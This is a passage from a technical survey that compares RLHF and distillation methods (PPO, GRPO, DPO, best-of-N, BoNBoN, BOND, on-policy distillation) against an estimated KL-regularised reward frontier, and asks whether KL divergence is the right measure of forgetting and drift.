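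| Method | BeaverTails: best gain | Share of frontier's highest gain | TL;DR: best gain | Share of frontier's highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

These shares probably exaggerate the gap at equal divergence, because some runs levelled off before the end of the range. A run that stopped at 4 nats should be compared with the frontier at 4 nats, where the possible gain is smaller.

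Best-of-N's near-perfect score is less informative at the top end of the frontier. The estimate there mostly reflects the best of 10,000 sampled responses, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. Best-of-N would nearly match this estimate even if the true frontier were much higher, so their agreement at a few nats is better evidence that best-of-N is close to optimal.

The shortfall of the trained models does not depend on the frontier estimate. Best-of-10,000 is an actual policy with a divergence of at most 8.21 nats, and on BeaverTails it gained 0.6 more than any of the trained models. The identity ε = λ·KL(π‖π_λ) turns this into a distance. With λ = 0.02, best-of-10,000 has a penalised gain of at least 2.722 − 0.02·8.21, or 2.558. The best GRPO run cannot have more than 2.117 in this range. Its shortfall is therefore at least 0.44, which puts it at least 22 nats from the tilted policy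 with λ = 0.02. (That run's penalty setting was 0.02, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards means that its own target had a somewhat different λ.)

Modest increases in group size did not close GRPO's gap to the frontier. On BeaverTails, raising the group size from 16 to 64 with the other listed settings unchanged increased the best gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. Two runs with identical listed settings differed by much more, at 1.909 and 2.104. On TL;DR, a group of 16 did slightly worse than a group of 8. Too few samples per prompt could still be the main problem, since even a group of 64 is tiny compared with 10,000.

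DPO was very sensitive to its learning rate. On BeaverTails with λ = 0.01, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ cut the best gain from 1.690 to 0.516. On TL;DR, the same change raised the best gain from 0.105 to 0.198. This fits the idea that step size controls how far DPO moves the model. Larger steps may have carried the Zephyr model out of the measured range before it gained much reward, while the smallest steps hardly moved the Pythia model.

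PPO's results varied widely too, from 0.918 to 2.084 on BeaverTails and from 0.011 to 0.214 on TL;DR. The two highest PPO runs on TL;DR were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of the main plot. A better-tuned run of any method might come closer to the frontier, so the table's results apply to these implementations and don't establish a limit on the methods.

Training with five random seeds gave fairly consistent results on BeaverTails. The area under the curve of gain against divergence ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and from 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO. PPO does better by this measure, although GRPO had the higher best gain. However, the areas may cover different ranges of divergence. On TL;DR, for example, PPO's areas reached 2.4, but a gain of 0.214 across all 7.96 nats would give only 1.7.

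### The 2023 result in which DPO beat PPO

The paper that introduced DPO reported a different ranking, with DPO earning the highest reward at every divergence. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews and then trained it to complete reviews positively. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. The 22 training runs included PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO with λ set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They measured reward and whole-response divergence every 100 steps. DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain PPO's lower curve.

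This does not conflict with Apple's results, because the 2023 experiment ranked DPO above PPO without estimating how far either was from the frontier. DPO could lead PPO while both were well below the best possible reward. EXO later outperformed DPO on a very similar task, which suggests that DPO had room to improve.

The ranking of the methods can also change with the task. In 2023 the classifier that scored the models had also labelled DPO's training pairs, so DPO was trained on the same preferences used to judge it. The Apple team trained DPO on human preference data, then scored it with a reward model fitted to such data. PPO, GRPO and best-of-N could all optimise that reward model's scores directly, including its errors, but DPO did not use those scores.

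Ji and colleagues' summarisation experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. According to their reward model, summaries from ordinary DPO beat those of the starting model 68% of the time. This rose to 83% when DPO could use the reward model's scores, but PPO reached 93% and best-of-128 reached 99%. EXO reached 92.5% from preference pairs alone, so ordinary DPO's lower win rate was not due only to lacking the scores. These win rates do not control for divergence, and part of the difference may come from some models having moved further from the starting model than others.

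### What a fair comparison requires

Two points on a plot of reward against divergence are comparable only if they use the same reward, reference policy and prompts. Changing the reference changes the divergence of every policy, and changing the reward changes the frontier. For DPO, using the same reward means labelling the preference pairs with the reward model that will score the trained policy. If people label the pairs instead, DPO's measured gap to the frontier includes both its optimisation error and the disagreement between those people and the reward model.

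The divergence should cover the whole response, because dividing it by the number of tokens would make a policy look closer to the reference just for writing longer answers. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, also has to match the policy whose divergence is being measured.

Each method needs to be tested over a range of penalties, learning rates and stopping points, and compared at equal divergence, because comparing the best gain over a wide range of divergences favours methods that move further from the reference model. The comparison also needs to state how the frontier's divergence budget is split between prompts, since GRPO and best-of-N lose some reward against a frontier with a single λ for all prompts, even when they do well on each prompt separately.

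### Does reward calibration close the gap?

Reward calibration replaces each score with the response's percentile under the reference policy. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) proposes it because reward models' scales are inconsistent. On ten test prompts with 100 responses each, the relation between scores and ranks differed considerably from prompt to prompt. A fixed λ can then be a strong penalty on one prompt and a weak one on another, simply because the spread of the reward scores differs.

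Before training, their method draws 100 responses per prompt from the reference. It replaces each new response's score with the fraction of those 100 that the response beats, counting ties as half. A standard inequality they cite gives a 95% chance that every calibrated score for a given prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. PPO then trains on the calibrated scores as usual.

In tests with PaLM 2 models, this improved the trade-off between win rate and divergence over several earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and matched the best of them on summaries. It performed about as well as GRPO with 100 responses per prompt, and both narrowed the gap to best-of-N. Balashankar and colleagues also found that the larger model used as a judge gave it a higher average raw score on the helpfulness task.

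Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that calibration can close the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. But the comparison with best-of-N used win rate, whereas the Apple frontier uses expected reward. Calibration also changes which policy is optimal. When the reward is a percentile, the optimal policy is almost the same as best-of-N, which earns about 93% of the frontier's gain at N = 100 if the original reward is normally distributed. Perfect training on calibrated scores could therefore remove most, but not all, of the gap in the Apple results.

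GRPO already rescales the rewards on each prompt, which Balashankar and colleagues treat as a form of calibration, yet the Apple team's GRPO runs reached only 77% and 73% of the frontier's highest gain. Inconsistent reward scales are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless groups of 4 to 64 responses were too small to correct them. A direct test would use PPO to train the same reference model on raw and on calibrated scores, then plot the raw reward of both runs against the estimated frontier.

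## What does distillation do to a policy's place on the frontier?

A developer who wants the results of best-of-N without generating N responses to every prompt can train a single model to copy it. Researchers call this distillation, and they use the same word for copying the outputs or token probabilities of a separate teacher model, and for fitting a policy to the differences between a reward model's scores. The student's position relative to the frontier depends on how close its target is to the frontier and on its copying errors.

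### How imitation error moves a policy

If the target is the tilted policy π_λ, then by the shortfall identity a student π scores λ·KL(π‖π_λ) lower than the target on the penalised objective. For example, at λ = 0.1, a student with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the tilted policy scores 0.2 lower.

Best-of-N has a shortfall of its own, which a student partly inherits. Write b for the best-of-N distribution. Splitting log(π/π_λ) into log(π/b) and log(b/π_λ) gives

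KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖b) + KL(b‖π_λ) + ( E_π[log(b/π_λ)] − E_b[log(b/π_λ)] ).

The student's copying error KL(π‖b) adds to best-of-N's distance from the optimum, but the bracketed term can be negative and cancel part of this sum.

For example, two students might imperfectly copy best-of-100 when the reward has a standard normal distribution. One behaves like best-of-100 with probability 0.95 and otherwise gives an ordinary response from the reference. The other behaves like best-of-100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise gives the same garbled text each time, which has average reward and probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference.

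| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π0 | Share of frontier's gain at same KL | Shortfall at λ = 0.399 | KL(student‖b) | KL(b‖student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 2.508 | 3.615 | 93% | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% reference responses | 2.382 | 3.255 | 93% | 0.170 | 4.54 | 0.047 |
| 1% garbled text | 2.483 | 4.523 | 83% | 0.575 | 1.58 | 0.010 |

The student that sometimes falls back on the reference is less far below the frontier than best-of-100. A lot of best-of-100's divergence from π0 comes from avoiding mediocre responses, and the student's lapses reduce that divergence. The student that sometimes produces the garbled text is closer to best-of-100 than the first student is, in both directions of KL. Yet it is much further below the frontier, because the text is so rare under π0 that producing it 1% of the time adds almost one nat of divergence. A low imitation loss therefore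 doesn't determine how far a student is below the frontier.

The last two columns also show what each direction of fitting penalises. A student trained on the target's samples minimises the forward KL, KL(target‖student). If it copies the target 99% of the time, its forward KL is at most 0.01 nats, whatever it does the other 1% of the time. Forward fitting preserves the variety of the target's responses but hardly penalises responses the target would never give. The reverse KL, KL(student‖target), penalises those heavily. But a student that drops half of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is infinite. This is why the two directions led to different policies in the earlier style-matching example.

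### BoNBoN

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model on the best and worst of each set of samples:

1. Draw eight responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Rank them with a reward model and keep the best, y_b, and the worst, y_w.
3. Train the policy on a weighted sum of two losses.

One loss is −log π(y_b|x), which is ordinary supervised training on best-of-N samples and minimises the forward KL. The other is

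( log[π(y_b|x)/π0(y_b|x)] − log[π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)] − c )²,

where c = (N−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)). This is the average difference between the two log-ratios under an exact copy of best-of-N. For N = 8 it is 18.15 nats.

Neither loss worked well alone. Supervised training improved only marginally on the reference. The contrastive loss shares a weakness with DPO: a policy can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice the probability tended to go to very long responses. Adding the supervised loss keeps the best response likely. Best-of-N only approximately minimises the contrastive loss, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the minimiser of both losses. The contrastive loss sets the same target difference of 18.15 nats for every pair, whereas under best-of-8 the difference varies between pairs and averages 18.15.

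The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B on dialogues and Reddit summaries, with one reward model both ranking the training samples and judging the results. BoNBoN had a better win rate for its divergence than DPO or a related method, IPO, including when those trained on the same best and worst samples. The DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates gave responses nearly twice as long as BoNBoN's. In the dialogue examples, one BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model. Best-of-8 sampling wins 89%, at a divergence of 1.2 nats.

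### Variational best-of-N and BOND

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) use PPO to minimise the reverse KL to best-of-N. Best-of-N is the tilted policy with λ = 1/(N−1) and reward log u, where u is the response's percentile, so their method amounts to ordinary penalised training with each score replaced by the logarithm of its percentile. They estimate the percentiles before training, typically from 200 reference responses per prompt. N is then a setting in the loss, and raising it requires no more samples but amplifies errors in the percentiles. With N = 1,000, mistaking a percentile of 0.996 for 0.999 changes the target log-probability by 3 nats, and 200 samples cannot reliably distinguish the two.

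They compared models trained to write positive film reviews with GPT-2 by how often each method appeared on the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beats on both reward and divergence. Their method accounted for half of the points on the front, whether reward was measured by average reward or by win rate. PPO accounted for 33% of the points for average reward and 4% for win rate, while DPO accounted for 10% and 42%, respectively. These shares depend partly on how many runs each method had, and they do not measure distance to the frontier. Best-of-N itself did better than every trained model, and supervised training on its samples again gave a poor trade-off.

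*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) minimises a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL. Its first experiment trained the language model T5 to summarise news articles, with N set to 4, 8 and 16. Equal weights reduced both divergences, while training on the forward KL alone produced summaries at a lower percentile. The benefit of mixing depends on what the student cannot represent. In the earlier example, where the policy must choose the style of each half of a response independently, equal weights leave the policy at the reference, as the forward KL alone does. The policy moves only if the reverse KL has more than about 91% of the weight.

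Copying best-of-N for a large N would require many samples, so Sessa and colleagues do it in stages. Taking the best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is the same as best-of-4, and ten perfect rounds would produce best-of-1,024, at 5.9 nats. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, merges the rounds into a continuous process. It uses an anchor, a copy of the model that starts at π0 and slowly follows the policy:

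1. For each prompt, sample one response from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Train the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, which is the forward part.
3. Give the policy's own response a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. Then take a reinforcement learning step with a KL penalty towards the anchor, which is the reverse part.
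4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's (2% in the main runs).

The reward in step 3 averages −2.77·(1−u)² for a response at percentile u of the anchor. This equals log u at the median but is flatter near the top. At the 90th percentile, it is −0.03, while log u is −0.11. Because of this mismatch, even perfect reverse fitting would not copy best-of-2 exactly. Each stage also starts from an imperfect student, so errors can accumulate.

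With Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward for its divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did at any of four penalties. The best J-BOND checkpoint also solved 54.2% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE checkpoint. J-BOND also beat a modified version of variational best-of-N that used J-BOND's crude two-sample reward instead of the 200-sample percentiles. These comparisons rank the trained models but don't show how far any of them is from the frontier.

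### Fitting a reward model's score differences

The teacher in reward-model distillation is a reward model, which scores responses but doesn't write them. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) propose the method in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* as a remedy for DPO's degenerate solutions. They prove that the problem in the earlier single-comparison example can arise whenever each response appears in only one pair. A sufficiently flexible policy can then minimise DPO's loss while giving the losing responses no probability, the winners almost none, and the rest to responses outside the data.

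Their method fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to minimise the average over pairs of

( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − λ·log[π(y1|x)/π0(y1|x)] + λ·log[π(y2|x)/π0(y2|x)] )².

Because the scores are finite, driving a losing response's probability to zero no longer reduces the loss. If the pairs cover every possible response and the reference policy gives each a positive probability, the minimiser is the tilted policy.

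For small errors, the loss can also be used to estimate the student's distance from the optimum. Suppose the pairs come from the student itself and the average squared error is L. The variance of log(π/π_λ) is then L/(2λ²), and KL(π‖π_λ) is about half of that, so the shortfall is about L/(4λ). With λ = 0.1, a typical error of 0.1 in the score differences gives a shortfall of about 0.025. Pairs from a fixed dataset can miss errors on responses that the student now produces often.

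The coverage condition matters because, in the earlier DPO example where A beat B and nobody had judged C, distilling only the difference between A and B still lets the policy move almost all its probability to C. The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can add new ones and score them automatically. Fisch and colleagues also offer a version that penalizes KL(π0‖π). This divergence is 2.8 nats for the policy that moved probability from B to A and 9.7 nats for the one that moved it to C, so the penalty distinguishes two policies with the same DPO loss.

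They tested the methods on summaries, with training data in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, served as the ground truth. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from five reward models with different length biases generally did best. On ordinary helpfulness data the advantage was small. The five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. These results show more robust training, but without divergences we cannot place the policies relative to the frontier. *Beyond RLHF* objects that the squared loss has no clear statistical justification, and proposes distilling the reward model's preference probabilities instead.

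### Copying a separate teacher

On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own responses, aims to minimise KL(π‖T), where T is the teacher. Adding and subtracting log π0 gives

−KL(π‖T) = E_π[ log(T/π0) ] − KL(π‖π0).

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this is the penalised objective with log(T/π0) as the reward and λ = 1. π0 cancels, so any model could serve as the reference. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derive the same identity token by token.

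Every teacher is optimal for its own log-ratio, so this does not yet imply anything about the original reward r. If the teacher is the tilted policy for r, with penalty λ_T and the same reference as the student, then log(T/π0) equals r/λ_T minus a constant. A student that matches this teacher exactly is at the same point on the frontier. An imperfect student π falls short of the optimum of the original objective by λ_T·KL(π‖T).

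If the teacher started from a different model, π_T, the log-ratio contains an extra term, log(π_T/π0), that doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose the two-response example, in which the tilted policy earns 0.9 at 0.368 nats, also includes a choice of spelling that the reward ignores. The student's reference, π0, uses British spelling 50% of the time, and the teacher's reference, π_T, uses it 99% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher earns 0.9 but is 1.005 nats from π0, where the frontier reward is 1. Measured from π_T, the same policy is exactly on the frontier. With a larger teacher from another family, most of the divergence may come from such differences, and the student's position on the plot is then weak evidence of how well either model was optimised for r.

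*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the extra term by using log(T/π_T), the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher, as the student's reward. If the teacher is the tilted policy relative to π_T, this log-ratio equals r up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The optimal student, under a penalty of weight 1 towards its own reference, then lies on its own frontier. If the teacher is far from optimal, as the trained models in Apple's tests were, its training errors become part of the student's reward.

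Yang, Liu and colleagues also multiply the log-ratio by a factor s, which makes the optimum proportional to π0^(1−s)·T^s. If the teacher is a tilted policy from π0, this optimum is the frontier policy with penalty λ_T/s. In the two-response example, where the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9, the student gives A a probability of 0.75 when s = 0.5 and 0.94 when s = 1.25. A student trained with s above 1 can therefore move further along the same frontier than its teacher.

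Their experiments partly fit this picture. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 15.4% of competition mathematics problems, and a teacher made from it by reinforcement learning solved 46.0%. Ordinary distillation reached 46.5% and distillation with s = 1.25 reached 48.0%, while another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. At s = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting errors in the log-ratio. When a smaller student learned from this kind of teacher, measuring the log-ratio from the teacher's starting model improved the results, as expected if the extra term is noise.

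Developers can also add a reward to distillation. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the optimal policy is then the teacher tilted by the reward. This policy is on the frontier measured from the teacher, but not necessarily on the one measured from π0.

### When the teacher favours text it would not write

Like tilting, successful distillation seems mainly to reweight responses that the student could already produce. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with JustRL, a teacher that other researchers had made from the same starting model by reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competitions rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. Yet with enough attempts, the untrained student solved 73 of the problems, and the trained student solved 65 of those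 and no others.

In another run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses ran to the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Before training, the student responses that scored highest under the teacher's token probabilities were already overlong and repetitive.

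A student with KL(π‖T) close to zero could not behave like this, because the difference in how often responses reach the limit implies a divergence of at least 3.8 nats. But that is less than 0.0005 nats per token over 8,000 tokens. The usual training update credits each token with its own log-ratio and ignores its effect on later tokens. A plausible explanation is that this update barely penalizes the student for continuing a repetitive text, since both models can easily predict the next token once the repetition has begun.

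Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse without changing the teacher. Leaving responses that hit the length limit out of training raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Supervised training beforehand also helped, because the student then started with better responses. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes a more direct check, which weights each action the teacher suggests by its effect on the student's expected reward and so discourages actions that lower it.

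## Is KL divergence the right cost to measure?

Every nat of divergence counts equally on the frontier. Developers limit divergence because they expect it to track how many of the reference policy's abilities fine-tuning destroys and how far the policy has moved from responses that the reward model scores accurately. If KL divergence tracks these badly, a policy on the frontier may be worse than one below it.

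### Does KL predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal give the main evidence that KL divergence is the right cost to measure. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills.

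To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train to convergence many times. They first trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic curve in KL(π0‖π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL(π‖π0), the order used for the frontier, explained 93%. Measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL(π0‖π) explained 71%.

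Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the divergence directly. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of training labels are equally correct. They found the set closest to the original network in KL and used it for supervised training. This network forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the policy a method reaches than on the method itself. They also prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0). That policy is the end of the frontier, where λ approaches zero.

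Later results are weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, but the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. Some of their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model show why:

| Training method | New task | KL(π0‖π) | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
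|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on its own correct answers | General knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | General knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | Following instructions | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | Arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

The model lost 26 points at 61 nats on one task but nothing at 71 nats on another. Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, so KL may still be useful for comparing runs on the same task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) similarly assumes that KL predicts forgetting only among policies with equal success on the new task. But even within the general-knowledge task, the supervised run with the larger divergence forgot less than the other supervised run.

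*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports eight correlations between per-token KL and forgetting, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54, for models trained on new documents. Each is based on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results therefore neither support nor refute the link. The same work has better evidence that some skills are more fragile than others, which KL does not take into account. Training on new documents mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that earlier post-training had improved most.

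Very large divergences are a more reliable sign of damage to the model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 48 ways of fine-tuning a Mistral model. Most of the resulting models had a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token from the base model, and helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3.

### Does a KL penalty prevent forgetting?

Penalising KL seems to help most when training would otherwise move the model a long way. In supervised fine-tuning, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a KL penalty could almost eliminate forgetting, though the model learned the new task somewhat less well. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting with and without a penalty, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. The penalty probably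 made little difference elsewhere because reinforcement learning already stays fairly close to the reference policy.

A penalty can also preserve only what the reference policy could already do. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the penalty worked well on coding problems, most of which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts. On mathematics, replaying solutions that the model had discovered during training retained them better than the penalty did.

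Another problem is that developers usually measure KL on prompts from the new task, while forgetting shows up on other prompts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but the penalty did not consistently help across three model sizes. Their method, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing method. It also had a much lower KL on prompts from those tasks.

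They also prove a bound. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average on the old prompts can change by at most

√(KL/2),

where KL is the whole-response divergence on those same prompts. (*TMS* (2026) has a looser version, √(2·KL).) A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a change of no more than 0.1. But at 2 nats the bound is 1, which any score between 0 and 1 satisfies anyway. A model that has moved by 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats away over a 200-token response, so the bound guarantees nothing for most fine-tuned models. At the divergences used in practice, the case for KL as a measure of forgetting depends on experiments.

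### Equal KL, different changes

Suppose the reference policy starts half of its replies with "Certainly" and half with "Sure". After fine-tuning, every reply starts with "Certainly" and nothing else changes. The divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

Suppose another fine-tuned policy keeps the old phrasing but gives a harmful reply 5% of the time, while the reference gives that reply about once in 56 million responses. Its divergence is also 0.693 nats. KL is an average over responses, so a huge change in the probability of a rare response can contribute no more than a small change that affects every response.

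Reversing the order of the arguments makes the comparison worse. KL(π0‖π) is only 0.05 nats for the harmful change but infinite for the harmless one, because the new policy in that case never outputs "Sure".

### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence gives much more weight to large increases in probability. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define it as

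χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[π/π0] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Chi-squared is 1 for the change of phrasing and about 139,000 for the rare harmful reply.

Chi-squared also has a direct connection to errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's responses is e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the responses of another policy is at most

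e·√(1 + χ²).

No similar bound holds for KL, because a policy with a small KL can still produce a very rare response on which the reward model is badly wrong.

When ties are negligible, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N is (N−1)²/(2N−1). At N = 100 it is 49.25, while KL is 3.62 nats. If e is 0.1, the reward model's average error on the responses that best-of-100 returns could be as large as 0.71. Doubling N to 200 adds only 0.69 nats of KL, but it about doubles chi-squared, to 99.25, and raises the largest possible error to 1.0. Each doubling of N therefore adds a small, steady amount of KL, while the largest possible error grows roughly as √N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can lose true reward at this rate, with a loss of at least about 0.17·e·√N.

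Changing the penalty also changes the optimal policy. With a penalty of λ·χ²/2, the optimum is

π/π0 = max(0, 1 + (r − m)/λ),

where m is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio now grows linearly with the reward, where under KL it grows exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, a chi-squared penalty can make a response at most 11 times as likely, while a KL penalty can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

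*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) modifies DPO by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, which breaks DPO's derivation. In the loss, π/π0 + log(π/π0) replaces log(π/π0).

They prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy with a small chi-squared divergence from the reference. The guarantees for ordinary DPO instead depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could produce. The chi-squared result assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, and its error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is 7.4 when R is 1 but about 22,000 when R is 5.

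Chi-squared doesn't measure whether a change is harmful, though. Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request half the time and the fine-tuned policy never refuses it. The KL is 0.693 nats and chi-squared is 1, exactly as for the change from "Sure" to "Certainly". Both divergences depend only on the probabilities of the responses, not their content, so detecting a harmful change requires a separate test of the behaviour.

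### A different cost can rank methods differently

KL and chi-squared are both related to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖π0) = log( E_π0[(π/π0)^α] ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio π/π0. Higher orders therefore give more weight to the responses whose probability rose most. For orders above 1, the policy with the highest expected reward at a given divergence has a ratio π/π0 proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) where the reward r is above some threshold t, and zero where it is below.

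At the highest orders, this policy keeps every response above the threshold, in the same proportions as before. Rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one passes a fixed reward, does the same. It needed more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same win rate, but it is optimal when divergence is measured by the largest probability ratio.

Changing how divergence is measured can also reverse the ranking of best-of-N and the tilted policy. The table uses a reward with a standard normal distribution and compares the methods at the same divergence as best-of-100, which has an expected reward of 2.508.

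| Cost | Cost of best-of-100 | Highest possible reward at that cost | Best-of-100's share | Tilted policy's reward at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.62 nats | 2.689 | 93% | 2.689 |
| Chi-squared | 49.25 | 2.517 | 99.6% | 1.979 |
| Largest ratio π/π0 | 100 | 2.665 | 94% | None within the limit |

When divergence is measured by chi-squared instead of KL, best-of-100 is almost optimal and the tilted policy gets about a fifth less reward, the reverse of their order under KL. The tilted policy does badly because it makes a few exceptional responses vastly more likely. If the reward is normally distributed, this increase has no limit, so no tilted policy can satisfy a cap on the ratio. A claim that a method is "close to the frontier" is therefore true only for a particular divergence. The gap between best-of-N and the trained models in Apple's tests might also be larger or smaller under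 a different divergence.

### Per token or per response?

Dividing KL by the number of tokens makes tasks with long and short answers easier to compare, but it hides the total change. The threshold of 0.3 nats per token corresponds to 6 nats for a 20-token answer and 600 nats for a 2,000-token one. An average also hides where the change occurs. Over 200 tokens, an average of 0.1 nats could come from a slight change of style throughout, or from 20 nats at the one token that determines whether the model refuses.

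Adding up the penalty token by token leaves the tilted policy as the optimum. Dividing each response's penalty by its length does not. If L is the number of tokens, the optimum becomes

log(π/π0) = L·(r − m)/λ − 1,

where m again makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose λ is 10 and two responses both score 0.1 above m. The one with 100 tokens keeps its old probability, while the one with 200 tokens becomes 2.7 times as likely. Length normalisation thus favours long responses among those that score well, even if the reward itself is indifferent to length.

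### Win rate or expected reward?

The vertical axis involves a similar choice. The frontier uses expected reward, but many papers plot the win rate against the reference policy, which best-of-N almost maximizes for a given KL. Two policies with the same KL can rank differently on these two measures. In the three-response example, best-of-4 has a lower expected reward than the tilted policy with the same KL but a higher win rate (72% versus 67%). This is because best-of-4 often returns the middle response, which counts as a full win over the most common response but adds little reward.

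In a safety example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a response that begins with a refusal and then provides malicious instructions may win against one that provides them immediately, although both are unsafe. They argue that expected reward avoids this problem and is especially suitable when a model grades responses against a written rubric, because the size of the score then has a clear meaning.

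Win rate also barely differs between methods once they nearly always beat the reference. Between best-of-100 and best-of-10,000, it rises only from 99.0% to 99.99%, while the expected reward rises from 2.51 to 3.85 if rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

However, expected reward is reliable only if the scale of the scores is reliable. If the rarest response in the example scores high because of a fault in the reward model, the tilted policy's advantage is an error. Win rate limits the effect of such a fault because a faulty score can count for no more than one win.

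For tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, and ties count as half, the win rate is 0.5 plus half the improvement in accuracy, so win rate and accuracy rank policies in the same order.

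## How close must a near-optimal policy be to the optimal one?

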